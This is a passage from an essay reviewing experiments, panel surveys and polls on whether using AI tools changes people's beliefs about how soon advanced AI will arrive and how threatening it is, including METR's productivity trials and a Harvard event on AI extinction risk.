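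The trend had continued on at least some tasks by 20 November 2026, when METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where tasks needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

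In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the chart greatly overstates what AI does in practice. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to Wanda's forecast, though Todd based it on an index of general ability rather than on timed tasks. Naam compares benchmark projections with company data on real work, where AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. An 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, but even the benchmark-based projections for 80% success are, by Naam's calculation, 33 to 41 times these real-world figures.

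The trend a person sees probably depends on the work they give AI. A programmer whose code either passes its tests or fails them may see rapid progress, while a manager who asks for advice on whom to promote may see very little. Task length matters too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Someone who gives AI only ten-minute jobs might therefore see it go from unreliable to reliable within a few releases, then notice little further change. To notice progress, people also have to remember how bad the old version was, which is harder once they are used to the new one.

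AI developers' staff may see further along the trend than anyone else. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. Its staff could watch progress that customers would see only later, if at all. But people can feel differently about the same steep trend. After using a much better model, Rosalind, who hopes for medical cures, and Piotr, who fears for his daughter's career, could both come to expect advanced AI sooner, and she would be more excited while he would be more afraid.

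### Why beliefs might not change

Use might also change nothing, because people may see the tool and the feared future system as unrelated, as some British flood victims once did with flooding and climate change. Someone may think of a chatbot as office software and of advanced AI as a robot from a film, so improvements in the chatbot don't make advanced AI seem nearer. Weber cites research in which reports about "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used a scientific name for the same disorder. If two names for one disease can produce different amounts of fear, people can easily have unconnected feelings about "my writing assistant" and "superintelligence".

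Even people who make the connection may interpret the experience to fit what they already believe, as people on both sides of the climate debate did with unusual weather. If an AI agent booked a family's flights for the wrong week, an enthusiast might call it an early fault that will be fixed, a sceptic might say the technology is mostly hype, and someone who already fears AI might say companies are releasing products they can't control. All three would become a little surer of their views, and the average date they expect for advanced AI would hardly move. If this is right, experience should have the most effect on people without firm opinions, and researchers should look at the spread of answers as well as the average.

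Beliefs about personal risk may be especially hard to change. Ford cites Neil Weinstein's 1980 research, which found that people rate their own chances of misfortune below average even after they learn the accurate figures. In 1983, W. Phillips Davison described a similar tendency for people to think that harmful influences affect others more than themselves. If this tendency is stable, AI users will expect less harm to themselves than to society, by the same margin however much they use AI.

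### What would count against each explanation

Several of these processes could affect one person at once and cancel out. Habituation, fondness, reassurance and not having seen rare failures would each explain a fall in worry equally well, so researchers need more specific results to tell them apart. The table shows how each process, acting alone, would affect perceived nearness and perceived threat. In some cases, the effect on perceived threat depends on whether the person welcomes advanced AI.

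| Mechanism | Effect of use on perceived nearness | Effect of use on perceived threat | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning odds from experience | Slightly further away, because rare successes count for too little | Lower for most users, higher for the few who have just met a serious failure | Users who have never met a serious failure take as many precautions as similar people who have read accurate failure rates |
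| Habituation | No change | Falls with repeated use, with a brief rise after a striking release | Worry stays level or rises as the same people keep using the same model |
| Liking through familiarity | No change | Lower for the tool, and for AI in general if there is spillover | People who receive a tool at random like it no more after months of use than at the start |
| Reassurance from limits | Further away | Lower, especially for people whose jobs AI threatens most | Users bring their dates forward as soon as AI overcomes a limit they had relied on |
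| Memorable moments | Nearer after a striking success | Higher after a harmful failure, lower if dull use replaces a frightening image | Beliefs move by the same amount whether or not a person can recall a striking example |
| Seeing improvement | Nearer | No fixed direction | People who have used several generations of AI give the same dates as newcomers who rate today's AI equally highly |
| Separate headings | No change | No change for future AI | Use shifts beliefs about advanced AI even among people who see no link between it and chatbots |
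| Prior beliefs | Little change on average, most among people without firm opinions | Little change on average, and firm opinions may harden | Committed enthusiasts and sceptics move towards each other after the same experience |
| Fixed sense of personal safety | No change | Personal threat stays below threat to society by the same margin | The margin widens or narrows as people use AI more |

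## Experiments that give people AI to use

AI users could be less worried than non-users because they have got used to AI, grown fond of it or been reassured by using it, or because calmer people take it up first. Randomised experiments can rule out the last explanation, and researchers began running them within months of ChatGPT's launch. The experiments have mostly measured how much people fear and like AI. None of the teams reported asking when advanced AI would arrive, and no participants worked with an AI agent, so the results are much stronger evidence about how threatening AI seems than about how near advanced AI seems.

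### Three office tasks with ChatGPT

The largest of these experiments took place in the United Kingdom in July 2023. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned 504 to do three work tasks with ChatGPT and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated document. A careful person could get full marks with or without AI. The survey took a median of 28 minutes. To encourage effort, the team paid double YouGov's usual rate, with a bonus for the best tenth of each group.

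Afterwards, everyone rated how likely they were to lose their job within five years to AI, other software or a robot, or to someone with better technological skills. They also said whether they agreed that people like them would benefit from AI, that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, that the government should limit some forms of AI, and that AI poses a serious threat to humanity.

On average, using ChatGPT made no difference to how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs, but it did make them warmer towards AI. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to agree with the two favourable statements, and 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI threatens humanity or that the government should limit it. By comparison, the pooled climate studies suggest that a day one degree hotter raises the share of people who worry about climate change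 by about 0.7 to 1.2 points.

This comparison makes the experiment's effect look somewhat too large. People answered just after doing the tasks, when any effect was probably strongest, and the researchers reduced a five-point scale to agreeing or not agreeing. Someone who went from agreeing that AI threatens humanity to being undecided therefore counted the same as someone who switched to disagreeing. Some of the 70 to 100 people may only have become undecided.

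Before collecting data, Haslberger and colleagues registered their predictions, which stops researchers from adjusting a hypothesis to fit the results. They predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI, because most research on earlier automation suggested this. They found the opposite, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the result.

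People who used ChatGPT also became more supportive of government retraining programmes, although they felt no more at risk themselves. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to do well out of AI but thought that others might not. They call this a sociotropic response, meaning one concerned with society rather than oneself. It would fit the tendency that Davison described for people to think harmful influences affect others more than themselves. But this explanation is less well supported, because it came later and the team didn't ask people whether they expected others to lose their jobs. They say that further research needs to test it directly.

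The percentages above come from the July 2024 working paper. In *Rage against the machine?*, the version accepted by the *Journal of European Public Policy*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) again conclude that using AI did not raise perceived job risk. In the abstract, they put more weight on the greater support for policies that help people back into work, such as retraining, and no longer mention that ChatGPT users placed themselves further to the left politically.

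Average perceived job risk did not change, but it differed in opposite directions for some groups. Among women who used ChatGPT, 7% thought they were likely to lose their job to someone better with technology, compared with 13% of women who did the tasks unaided. Among men, the figures were 10% and 8%. They were 14% and 6% among people without a degree, and 8% and 11% among graduates. Perhaps some women found that they could use ChatGPT as well as colleagues who had praised it, while some people without a degree realised how much better a skilled user might be at their job.

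Some of these differences may be due to chance. The team compared answers to six questions by gender, education, age and occupation, making 24 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Gender, education and using ChatGPT made no difference to people's answers about whether a machine would take their job.

The job questions came closest in these experiments to measuring how near people think advanced AI is, because they gave a date and concerned the person's own life. People who had just watched ChatGPT rewrite an email were no more likely to think that AI would replace them by 2028. However, answers to this question depend on how threatened people feel as well as how near they think AI is. Someone who became convinced that AI would transform her office within three years but was confident of keeping her own job would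 have given the same answer as before.

A small effect could also have gone unnoticed. If about 10% of each group expected to lose their jobs, chance alone could easily make the two groups differ by up to 3.6 percentage points. A real rise from 10% to 13% would often have been hard to tell from chance.

Other features of the design could have made AI look better or worse than it would in everyday use. The researchers chose tasks that would show off what generative AI can do, and the vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful or very useful. People who choose their own tasks probably see it fail more often. The comparison group all had ChatGPT accounts, so they may have been annoyed at having to edit an email by hand. They also already knew something about what ChatGPT could do, so the effect on complete newcomers might be larger. However, only 30% of the sample used ChatGPT at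 least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. When the team left out the frequent users, the results pointed the same way, although some were no longer statistically significant.

In earlier experiments, researchers told people about automation instead of letting them use it, and some of the results were quite different. Haslberger and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang (2022) in which information about the risks of automation changed people's beliefs about those risks but not their policy preferences. In another experiment, by Gallego and colleagues (2022), telling people about technological risks made them more supportive of slowing technological change. People who used ChatGPT, by contrast, became less supportive of government limits on AI. This resembles the difference between reading about a risk and learning about it from experience, since the readers were told of a danger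 and the users spent half an hour without encountering one. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier experiments were not about ChatGPT and nobody in the UK experiment read a warning.

### A first conversation, and how far its effects spread

Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, tested for spillover in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the others had none. The researchers registered the experiment in advance and described it as a proof of concept.

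People who had talked to the chatbot were less afraid of it, enjoyed it more, and had a more critical and realistic idea of what it could do. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Their hopes for what AI could do for society didn't change.

This pattern fits the idea that people think about today's tools and future systems separately. Someone who has chatted with a program for a few minutes can imagine a doctor using something similar, but she may not see the conversation as evidence about a machine that helps to govern a country. The pattern also fits the idea that people are reassured by a tool's limits, since fear of the chatbot fell as people became more critical of its abilities. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the people who became less afraid were the ones who had been disappointed.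 If people who were impressed by the chatbot lost just as much of their fear, fondness for it would be a better explanation.

Schmidt and colleagues found that fear fell in medicine but not in speculative areas. This seems to conflict with the UK experiment, in which half an hour with ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, a very abstract worry. One possible reason is that the UK participants had already used chatbots, or at least signed up for one, and worked on office tasks instead of having a conversation. But the difference in sample size may be enough to explain the disagreement. If half of a group of 110 people thought that AI threatened humanity, and a conversation cut this to 40% in a second group of 110, researchers would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. (Answers on a finer scale would improve the odds somewhat.)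 So an experiment with 220 people would probably miss an effect as large as any in the UK results. The conversation may have reduced fear only in medicine, or it may have reduced fear in both areas but more in medicine.

Two American psychologists, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, also tested a brief conversation with AI. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, they recruited 402 US residents online in June 2023 and randomly split them into two groups. One group talked to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before taking a survey, and the other took the survey without talking to a chatbot. Replika and Anima are companion chatbots, which offer friendship more than help with work. The survey included statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

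Most people disagreed with that statement and others like it, and tended to agree somewhat more with positive ones. People who were more agreeable, sociable or comfortable with technology had more favourable views, while lonelier and more anxious people had less favourable ones. In the abstract of *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano say they studied how a brief chat affected people's attitudes, but they list results only on the public's overall views and how these vary with personality. Those results describe American opinion in mid-2023 but don't show whether ten minutes with a chatbot changed it.

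Even so, the links with personality suggest a likely source of selection bias in other surveys, if sociable people who are at ease with technology are also more likely to use AI. They also suggest that a short chat may affect beliefs less than decades-old differences in temperament do.

### Five evenings of conversation

Most people who use chatbots go back to them. To see whether repeated use has more effect, a team at Singapore Management University asked students and others recruited through a local university to talk to ChatGPT as they would to a friend, for five minutes a night from Monday to Friday. For another five nights, the same people wrote a journal instead. The researchers randomly decided who would chat first, left a two-day gap between the two weeks and gave everyone the same survey at the end of each. The experiment, described in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with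 AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), ran between March and June 2025 and used GPT-4o, a much newer model than the ones in the 2023 experiments.

Comparing people with themselves helps when a sample is small, and this one had only 52 people. The team started with 86, but 13 missed a compulsory briefing, 15 didn't follow the instructions or finish the surveys, and six withdrew. Those who remained may have been more conscientious than most chatbot users.

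After five evenings with ChatGPT, people rated the technology as far more empathetic than after five evenings of journaling (67.8 out of 100 compared with 51.6, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations). They also rated it as a little more alive. Their other views of AI were nearly the same after both activities. General attitude to AI averaged 3.37 on a five-point scale after chatting and 3.40 after journaling, trust in AI averaged 3.30 and 3.25, and ratings of its intelligence averaged 3.70 after both. Ratings of its safety were also almost identical, but the three questions used to measure it agreed poorly with each other, so that result is less reliable than the others.

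Someone can therefore come to feel that a chatbot understands her without thinking it any more intelligent. The increase in perceived empathy was too large to put down to chance. The evidence that the chatbot came to seem more alive was much weaker, because the team compared 19 measures and could expect about one false positive by chance.

The Singapore experiment detected no change in general attitudes, but it could have missed a small one. Its margin of error allowed for a true difference anywhere from 0.15 points lower to 0.10 points higher after the week of chatting. If seven in every hundred people moved up one step on a five-point scale, the average would rise by only 0.07 points, so an effect as large as some of those in the UK experiment could have gone undetected in Singapore.

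The design may also have hidden some of the effect. The team didn't measure anyone's views at the start, and 27 of the 52 people had their five conversations with ChatGPT the week before they took the journaling survey. If the conversations had changed their minds for good, their two surveys would have given similar results, and the researchers would have recorded no effect. Most university students had also probably used ChatGPT before 2025, so another 25 minutes might not have taught them much.

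Another small experiment also found little change in attitudes to AI after a single session. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, 110 people in Hong Kong chatted with a counselling chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The researchers told half of them that it was an AI and the other half that it was a human. Among those told it was an AI, the average score for positive attitudes to AI went from 3.50 before the chat to 3.48 afterwards, and the score for negative attitudes, on a separate scale, went from 3.00 to 3.09. Neither change was statistically significant.

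The group who thought they were talking to a human is a check on these figures, because people can't easily change their opinion of AI because of a conversation they don't know is with one. Their positive score rose by 0.12, the largest of the four changes in the experiment, and this wasn't quite significant either. Scores like these evidently vary by about a tenth of a point for reasons unrelated to AI, such as people's mood or having seen the questions before, so much smaller changes will be hard to detect in small groups.

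### How well people judge what AI does for them

People who revise their beliefs about AI after using it have to rely on their own impression of how well it worked. An early 2025 trial by METR, the nonprofit that measures AI's time horizons, showed how wrong that impression can be. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

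Before they began, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that AI had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers who were not taking part to forecast the effect. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

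The programmers knew their projects very well, had a clear task and were paid to take part in a study of speed. If they misjudged whether AI was saving them time, someone using it to plan a holiday or write a school newsletter is unlikely to do better. Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and more time writing instructions, checking the results and waiting. This may help explain their mistake, since such work may feel easier even when it takes longer, and people may confuse saving effort with saving time.

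The trial had only 16 participants, and its margin of error ran from 2% slower to 39% slower. It is also weak evidence about beginners, or about programmers working on unfamiliar code, who have more to gain from help. And being slower with AI doesn't mean that AI can't do the work. A programmer could be right about what the model can do but wrong about whether it saved her time, for example if she spent 40 minutes fixing code that she would have written correctly in 30.

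METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In results published in February 2026, the ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took an estimated 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out AI having made no difference, but both suggest that the large slowdown of early 2025 had gone.

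METR had little confidence in these figures because it could randomise only the tasks that programmers chose to submit. As AI improved, many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without it, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. They probably held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial is likely to have underestimated the time saved.

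Mistakes like these could affect how quickly people think AI is improving. Imagine that one of the returning programmers, Magda, felt 20% faster with AI in early 2025 and still felt 20% faster a year later. She might conclude that the tools had hardly improved. But if METR's two estimates were right for her, a job that would take two hours without AI took 143 minutes with it in the first year and 98 in the second. She would miss most of the progress because she thought AI was already helping her a lot when it was slowing her down. Her colleague Ravi, who gave up on Cursor in 2025 and tried it again in 2026, would notice the change at once. People's sense of the trend may therefore depend on how accurately they judged the earlier tools, as well as on how many generations of AI they have used.

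This is also a reason for caution about the UK experiment. The people who rated ChatGPT as useful may have been right, but they warmed to AI because they thought it was useful. People can become more positive about AI even when using it wasted their time, if they didn't notice.

### What short sessions leave out

The people in Singapore chatted for only 25 minutes. Someone who uses AI for an hour each working day uses it for about 130 hours in six months, more than 300 times as long. According to several explanations psychologists have offered, experience should change heavy users' beliefs most, but experiments have barely studied these users. A person who has one half-hour session is also very unlikely to see any of the rare failures that might frighten a regular user, so if short trials make people calmer, that may be part of the reason.

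People also can't observe a trend in half an hour. If people come to expect advanced AI sooner mainly because they have watched AI improve, then these experiments left out the experience that would change their minds. Researchers could fix this cheaply by having people do the same task with an old model and then with a new one. A person who saw GPT-3.5 fail at a tax question that a 2026 model answered correctly would learn something about the pace of improvement, even in a single sitting.

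We also don't know how long the effects last. The UK researchers asked their questions only once, at the end of the survey. People's warmth towards AI could fade as quickly as worry about climate change does after a hot spell, or it could grow as they keep using the tool. Finding out would take a second survey some weeks later.

AI products have changed as well, and watching an agent finish a whole project might make a person feel much closer to losing her job than watching a chatbot tidy up an email. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports that the UK researchers share this concern. They note that in mid-2023 ChatGPT was new and not deeply integrated into workplaces, and they think people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

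Some of the same researchers are now studying how people weigh expert forecasts against their own encounters with AI when they form views on social policy (Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, a conference paper). Most people outside AI companies get both kinds of information. A nurse may hear on the radio that experts expect AI to transform medicine by 2030, then have a chatbot give her an invented drug dose the same day. Her expectations will depend largely on which of the two she believes.

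To test whether using AI makes advanced AI seem nearer, researchers would have to ask people directly when they expect it. They could give participants a fixed definition, such as AI that can do most skilled mental work, and ask for the year by which participants think it has an even chance of arriving. They could ask this before giving half the group an AI agent and again a few months later, along with separate questions about what AI can do now, how fast it is improving and how much harm it might cause.

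Detecting an effect of AI use on when people expect advanced AI would take a fairly large sample. People's answers range from next year to never, and a few people who say 2200 could distort a simple average. It is better to compare proportional changes in the number of years people expect to wait. Suppose that the typical answer is ten years and that about two-thirds of people say between four and 27 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cut in the typical wait from ten years to eight, researchers would need about 315 people in each group. To detect a cut from ten years to nine, they would need about 1,400. With 110 in each group, about as many as Schmidt and colleagues probably had, they could reliably detect only a cut from ten years to less than seven. They would also have to decide how to handle people who say "never", who can't be included in this kind of calculation but may well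 be the people whose minds it would be most interesting to change.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI for months may be harder still. METR could not persuade some programmers to give up AI for even one task, although it paid them. Chatbots are now in search engines, phones and office software, so in many countries hardly anyone uses no AI. Researchers would do better to compare people who receive a powerful agent with people who keep using whatever they already have, although that would answer a narrower question than whether using AI makes advanced AI seem nearer.

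## Asking the same questions again as use spreads

Most experiments with chatbots have lasted only minutes, too short a time for people to get used to AI or see it improve. Repeated surveys can cover months or years, but people decide for themselves whether to use AI during that time. The most useful of these surveys are panels, which question the same people each time.

### Danes before and after ChatGPT

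In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, researchers in Denmark asked people in the Central Denmark Region whether the benefits of AI in health care outweighed the risks. Some members of a patient panel at the researchers' diabetes centre later said that trying ChatGPT had impressed them and changed their minds. In 2024 the researchers asked the question again, and also asked who had used ChatGPT. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of the 5,899 people who replied both times. Their average age was 65 and about half had diabetes. By 2024, 1,195 (20%) had used ChatGPT, though only 155 used it often.

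| Answer about AI in health care | Users, 2022 | Users, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | Non-users, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 61.5% | 55.7% | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| Benefits and risks are equal | 16.9% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Don't know | 18.9% | 17.2% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

"Users" here means people who had tried ChatGPT by 2024. They were already more favourable to AI than the others in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap was 26 percentage points in both years. A researcher who had only the 2024 survey might have attributed that gap to ChatGPT.

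ChatGPT may still have changed some minds, particularly among people who answered "don't know" in 2022. Of the 226 users in this group, 65 (29%) had moved to "benefits" by 2024, compared with 272 of the 2,010 non-users (14%). Isaksen and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of moving to "benefits" are the number of people who did so divided by the number who didn't, which is 65/161 (0.40) for users and 272/1,738 (0.16) for non-users. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.6.

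The published odds ratio is 3.21, with a 95% interval from 2.34 to 4.40. The team compared people who moved to "benefits" only with those who stayed unsure, adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighted the sample to resemble the region's population. The interval is well above 1, which would mean no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the raw figures, users were about twice as likely to change their minds. The odds ratio is larger partly because it compares odds rather than probabilities.

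The effect of using ChatGPT is also hard to separate from the traits of the people who try it. In the same analysis, the odds of moving to "benefits" were eight times as high for people with more than 15 years of education as for people with under ten. The team adjusted for education but had no measure of curiosity or of how much people had read about AI. It also didn't record when people first used ChatGPT. Some may have become more positive about AI in 2023 after reading a newspaper article, and tried ChatGPT for that reason.

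Opinion grew more cautious overall, even among users, because the unsure users who moved towards "benefits" were outnumbered by users who moved away from it. Of the 735 users who had chosen "benefits" in 2022, 215 gave a different answer two years later. Only 146 users moved the other way, including the 65 who had been unsure, so the number choosing "benefits" fell by 69. The odds ratio compares users with non-users in the same group, so it can be large even while both become more cautious. Isaksen and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have affected everyone's views.

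They also say that the drift was weaker among users, which is true by one measure, since 29% of favourable users changed their answer, compared with 48% of favourable non-users. But the share who thought the risks were greater rose slightly more among users, as the table shows. Before weighting, unsure users were more likely than unsure non-users to move to "benefits" and to "risks", although in the weighted analysis the difference for "risks" could be due to chance. Using ChatGPT may therefore have helped undecided people reach a view, usually a favourable one. Among people who already thought the benefits and risks were equal, users were no more likely than non-users to move to "benefits". This fits the idea that experience matters most to people without firm opinions.

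### American views of AI in medicine

*Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT* (Sobolev and Sleboda, 2025), a University of Southern California working paper, can't show change because it uses each question only once. In the larger of its two 2024 surveys, of 10,035 US adults, 24% had used a tool such as ChatGPT and 15% would trust a diagnosis from AI at least as much as one from a human expert. Users had 90% higher odds of such trust than people who had never heard of these tools or weren't sure. People who had only heard of them had 74% higher odds, so most of the difference was present without any use.

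In the second survey, 713 people from the larger one read about an AI system that detects early signs of cervical cancer. Those who had used AI found the system more exciting and saw more potential in it, but were no less afraid of it, so hope and fear seem to be partly separate here too.

The better evidence on change over time in the United States comes from two surveys of about 3,100 adults each, conducted in May 2023 and November 2025. *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* (Rader, Gertz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share who had heard "a lot" about generative AI rose from 26.5% to 42.9%. The share who thought AI was better than clinicians at diagnosis rose by four percentage points, but the shares who would be comfortable with AI-led primary care or therapy each changed by one point or less.

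The average stayed flat, but Democrats became nine points less comfortable with AI-led primary care, while Republicans became five points more comfortable. Republicans had replaced Democrats as the more favourable party by 2025. Opinions on AI may be starting to divide along party lines, as opinions on climate change did. But Rader and colleagues surveyed different people each time, so they can't tell whether individual Democrats changed their minds or different people called themselves Democrats.

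### Six surveys of the same people

Surveys two years apart can't show what happened in between. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed a group of Americans every two months from September 2024 to July 2025 for *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*. The project aimed to track how people's use of AI, trust in it and willingness to hand tasks to it developed together.

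Use appears to have grown. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, reports that 76% of participants used AI in the first survey and 89% in the sixth. But the number of participants fell from 1,007 to 514, with users falling from about 766 to 459 and non-users from 241 to 55. Some non-users took up AI and others left the study, and the percentages don't show how many did each.

The study also lost some of the people whose experience would be most revealing. According to the questionnaire *AI Trends_Wave3*, the January 2025 survey ended immediately for anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it soon, which excluded people who had tried AI and rejected it. It also defined use broadly, including the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, so someone who had only asked a smart speaker for the weather could count as a user.

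Participants rated how trustworthy their favourite AI was and how uneasy it made them, including whether it gave them "an indefinable fear". In a conference abstract, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Nico Ehrhardt of the institute describes comparing each person with their own average over the six surveys to test whether someone who finds AI less creepy than usual in March trusts it more in May, and whether losing trust affects people more than gaining it. The abstract reports no results. The team has put the data online in Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues' *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, where it noted in January 2026 that it was still analysing several parts.

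Ehrhardt's doctoral thesis, defended in August 2026, draws on several studies. The institute's summary, *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), reports that people often considered AI riskier and less trustworthy than human experts but still preferred it in some situations. Trusting AI also didn't automatically make people willing to delegate to it. Rising use is therefore poor evidence that people see AI as less risky.

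WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI* describes a six-wave study of more than 1,000 Americans over ten months, probably the Tübingen study, though the abstract doesn't name it. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to tell it about themselves, particularly in personal matters. Delegation of writing at work held fairly steady. This is a second-hand account, but the pattern would make sense if people were learning which tasks they wanted to keep for themselves.

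In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a survey that followed people over three waves, participants came to see AI as more reliable but grew less confident that it kept their data safe. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people in an experiment with repeated chatbot sessions found the chatbot increasingly competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Perceived capability can therefore rise with use for at least a few sessions, but these findings don't show whether the same people came to think that far more capable AI was near.

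### An hour of argument

People can also change their minds about AI without using it. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and took questions for another 13. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

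Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before-and-after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. The median answer rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each bracket, rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

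Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who said they had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates, nobody lowered theirs, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. But the researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone startled by an argument might then say she had known less about the subject than she would have claimed an hour earlier, which would make the newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

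The audience was also unusual, because people who attend a talk arguing that AI may kill everyone are already interested in the idea. Their median before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers weren't asked to assume unimpeded development. About half the audience didn't complete both surveys. If none of those people changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was about three points.

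The study had no control group, so Kestin and Soares can't say how many people changed their answers simply because they were asked twice or felt they should agree with the speaker. The survey was anonymous, but the two men who ran the study were also the speaker and the moderator. A stronger design would have randomly assigned half the registrants to a lecture on another subject.

Half an hour of using ChatGPT in the UK experiment made people less likely to say that AI threatens humanity, while an hour of argument at Harvard made people think catastrophe more likely. That would fit the idea that people judge a risk differently when they hear it described than when they learn about it from experience, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to test this.

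### Whole countries

In the six countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed in 2024 and 2025, the share of people who had ever used a system such as ChatGPT rose from 40% to 61%, and weekly use rose from 18% to 34%, according to the Social Science Research Council. Opinion has changed far less, and the direction of the change depends on the question asked.

The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that the share who agreed rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share at 59% in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the share who said AI made them nervous also rose, from 50% to 52%, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, which cites the same report. Optimism may have declined since then, as people in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos (2026)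 surveyed in both 2025 and 2026 were less likely in 2026 to see more benefits than drawbacks. About as many people now say they are excited as nervous, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that they are often the same people.

Americans have become more negative about AI. In polls by Quinnipiac University, the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Only 10% of Americans told Pew that they were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. Attitudes have also worsened quickly among young people, who use chatbots heavily. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* describes a Gallup poll in which the share of people aged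 14 to 29 who were excited about AI fell from 36% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while the share who were angry rose from 22% to 31%. Germany may be an exception, since the Weizenbaum Institute's *Findings* (2026) reports a positive trend in attitudes there.

In 2026, 66% of Ipsos respondents said AI products would profoundly change people's daily lives in the next three to five years, which is fairly close to a measure of perceived nearness. Compared with 2022, before ChatGPT, that share had risen in half of the countries and fallen in the other half. If use reliably made AI's effects seem nearer, we might expect a rise almost everywhere. But 54% said AI had already changed their lives profoundly in the past three to five years, and some of them may have answered no about the future because they thought the biggest change had already happened.

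The national figures in American polls can't show whether using AI makes people more afraid of it, because worry can rise for other reasons as use spreads. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 use AI. Half of the users are worried about it, compared with 60% of the non-users, and the whole difference is due to use. In total, 570 people are worried. A year later, the number of users has doubled to 600, but alarming news has raised worry by eight percentage points among users and non-users alike. Now 620 people are worried, even though using AI made the new users less likely to worry. Without the news, the number would have fallen to 540.

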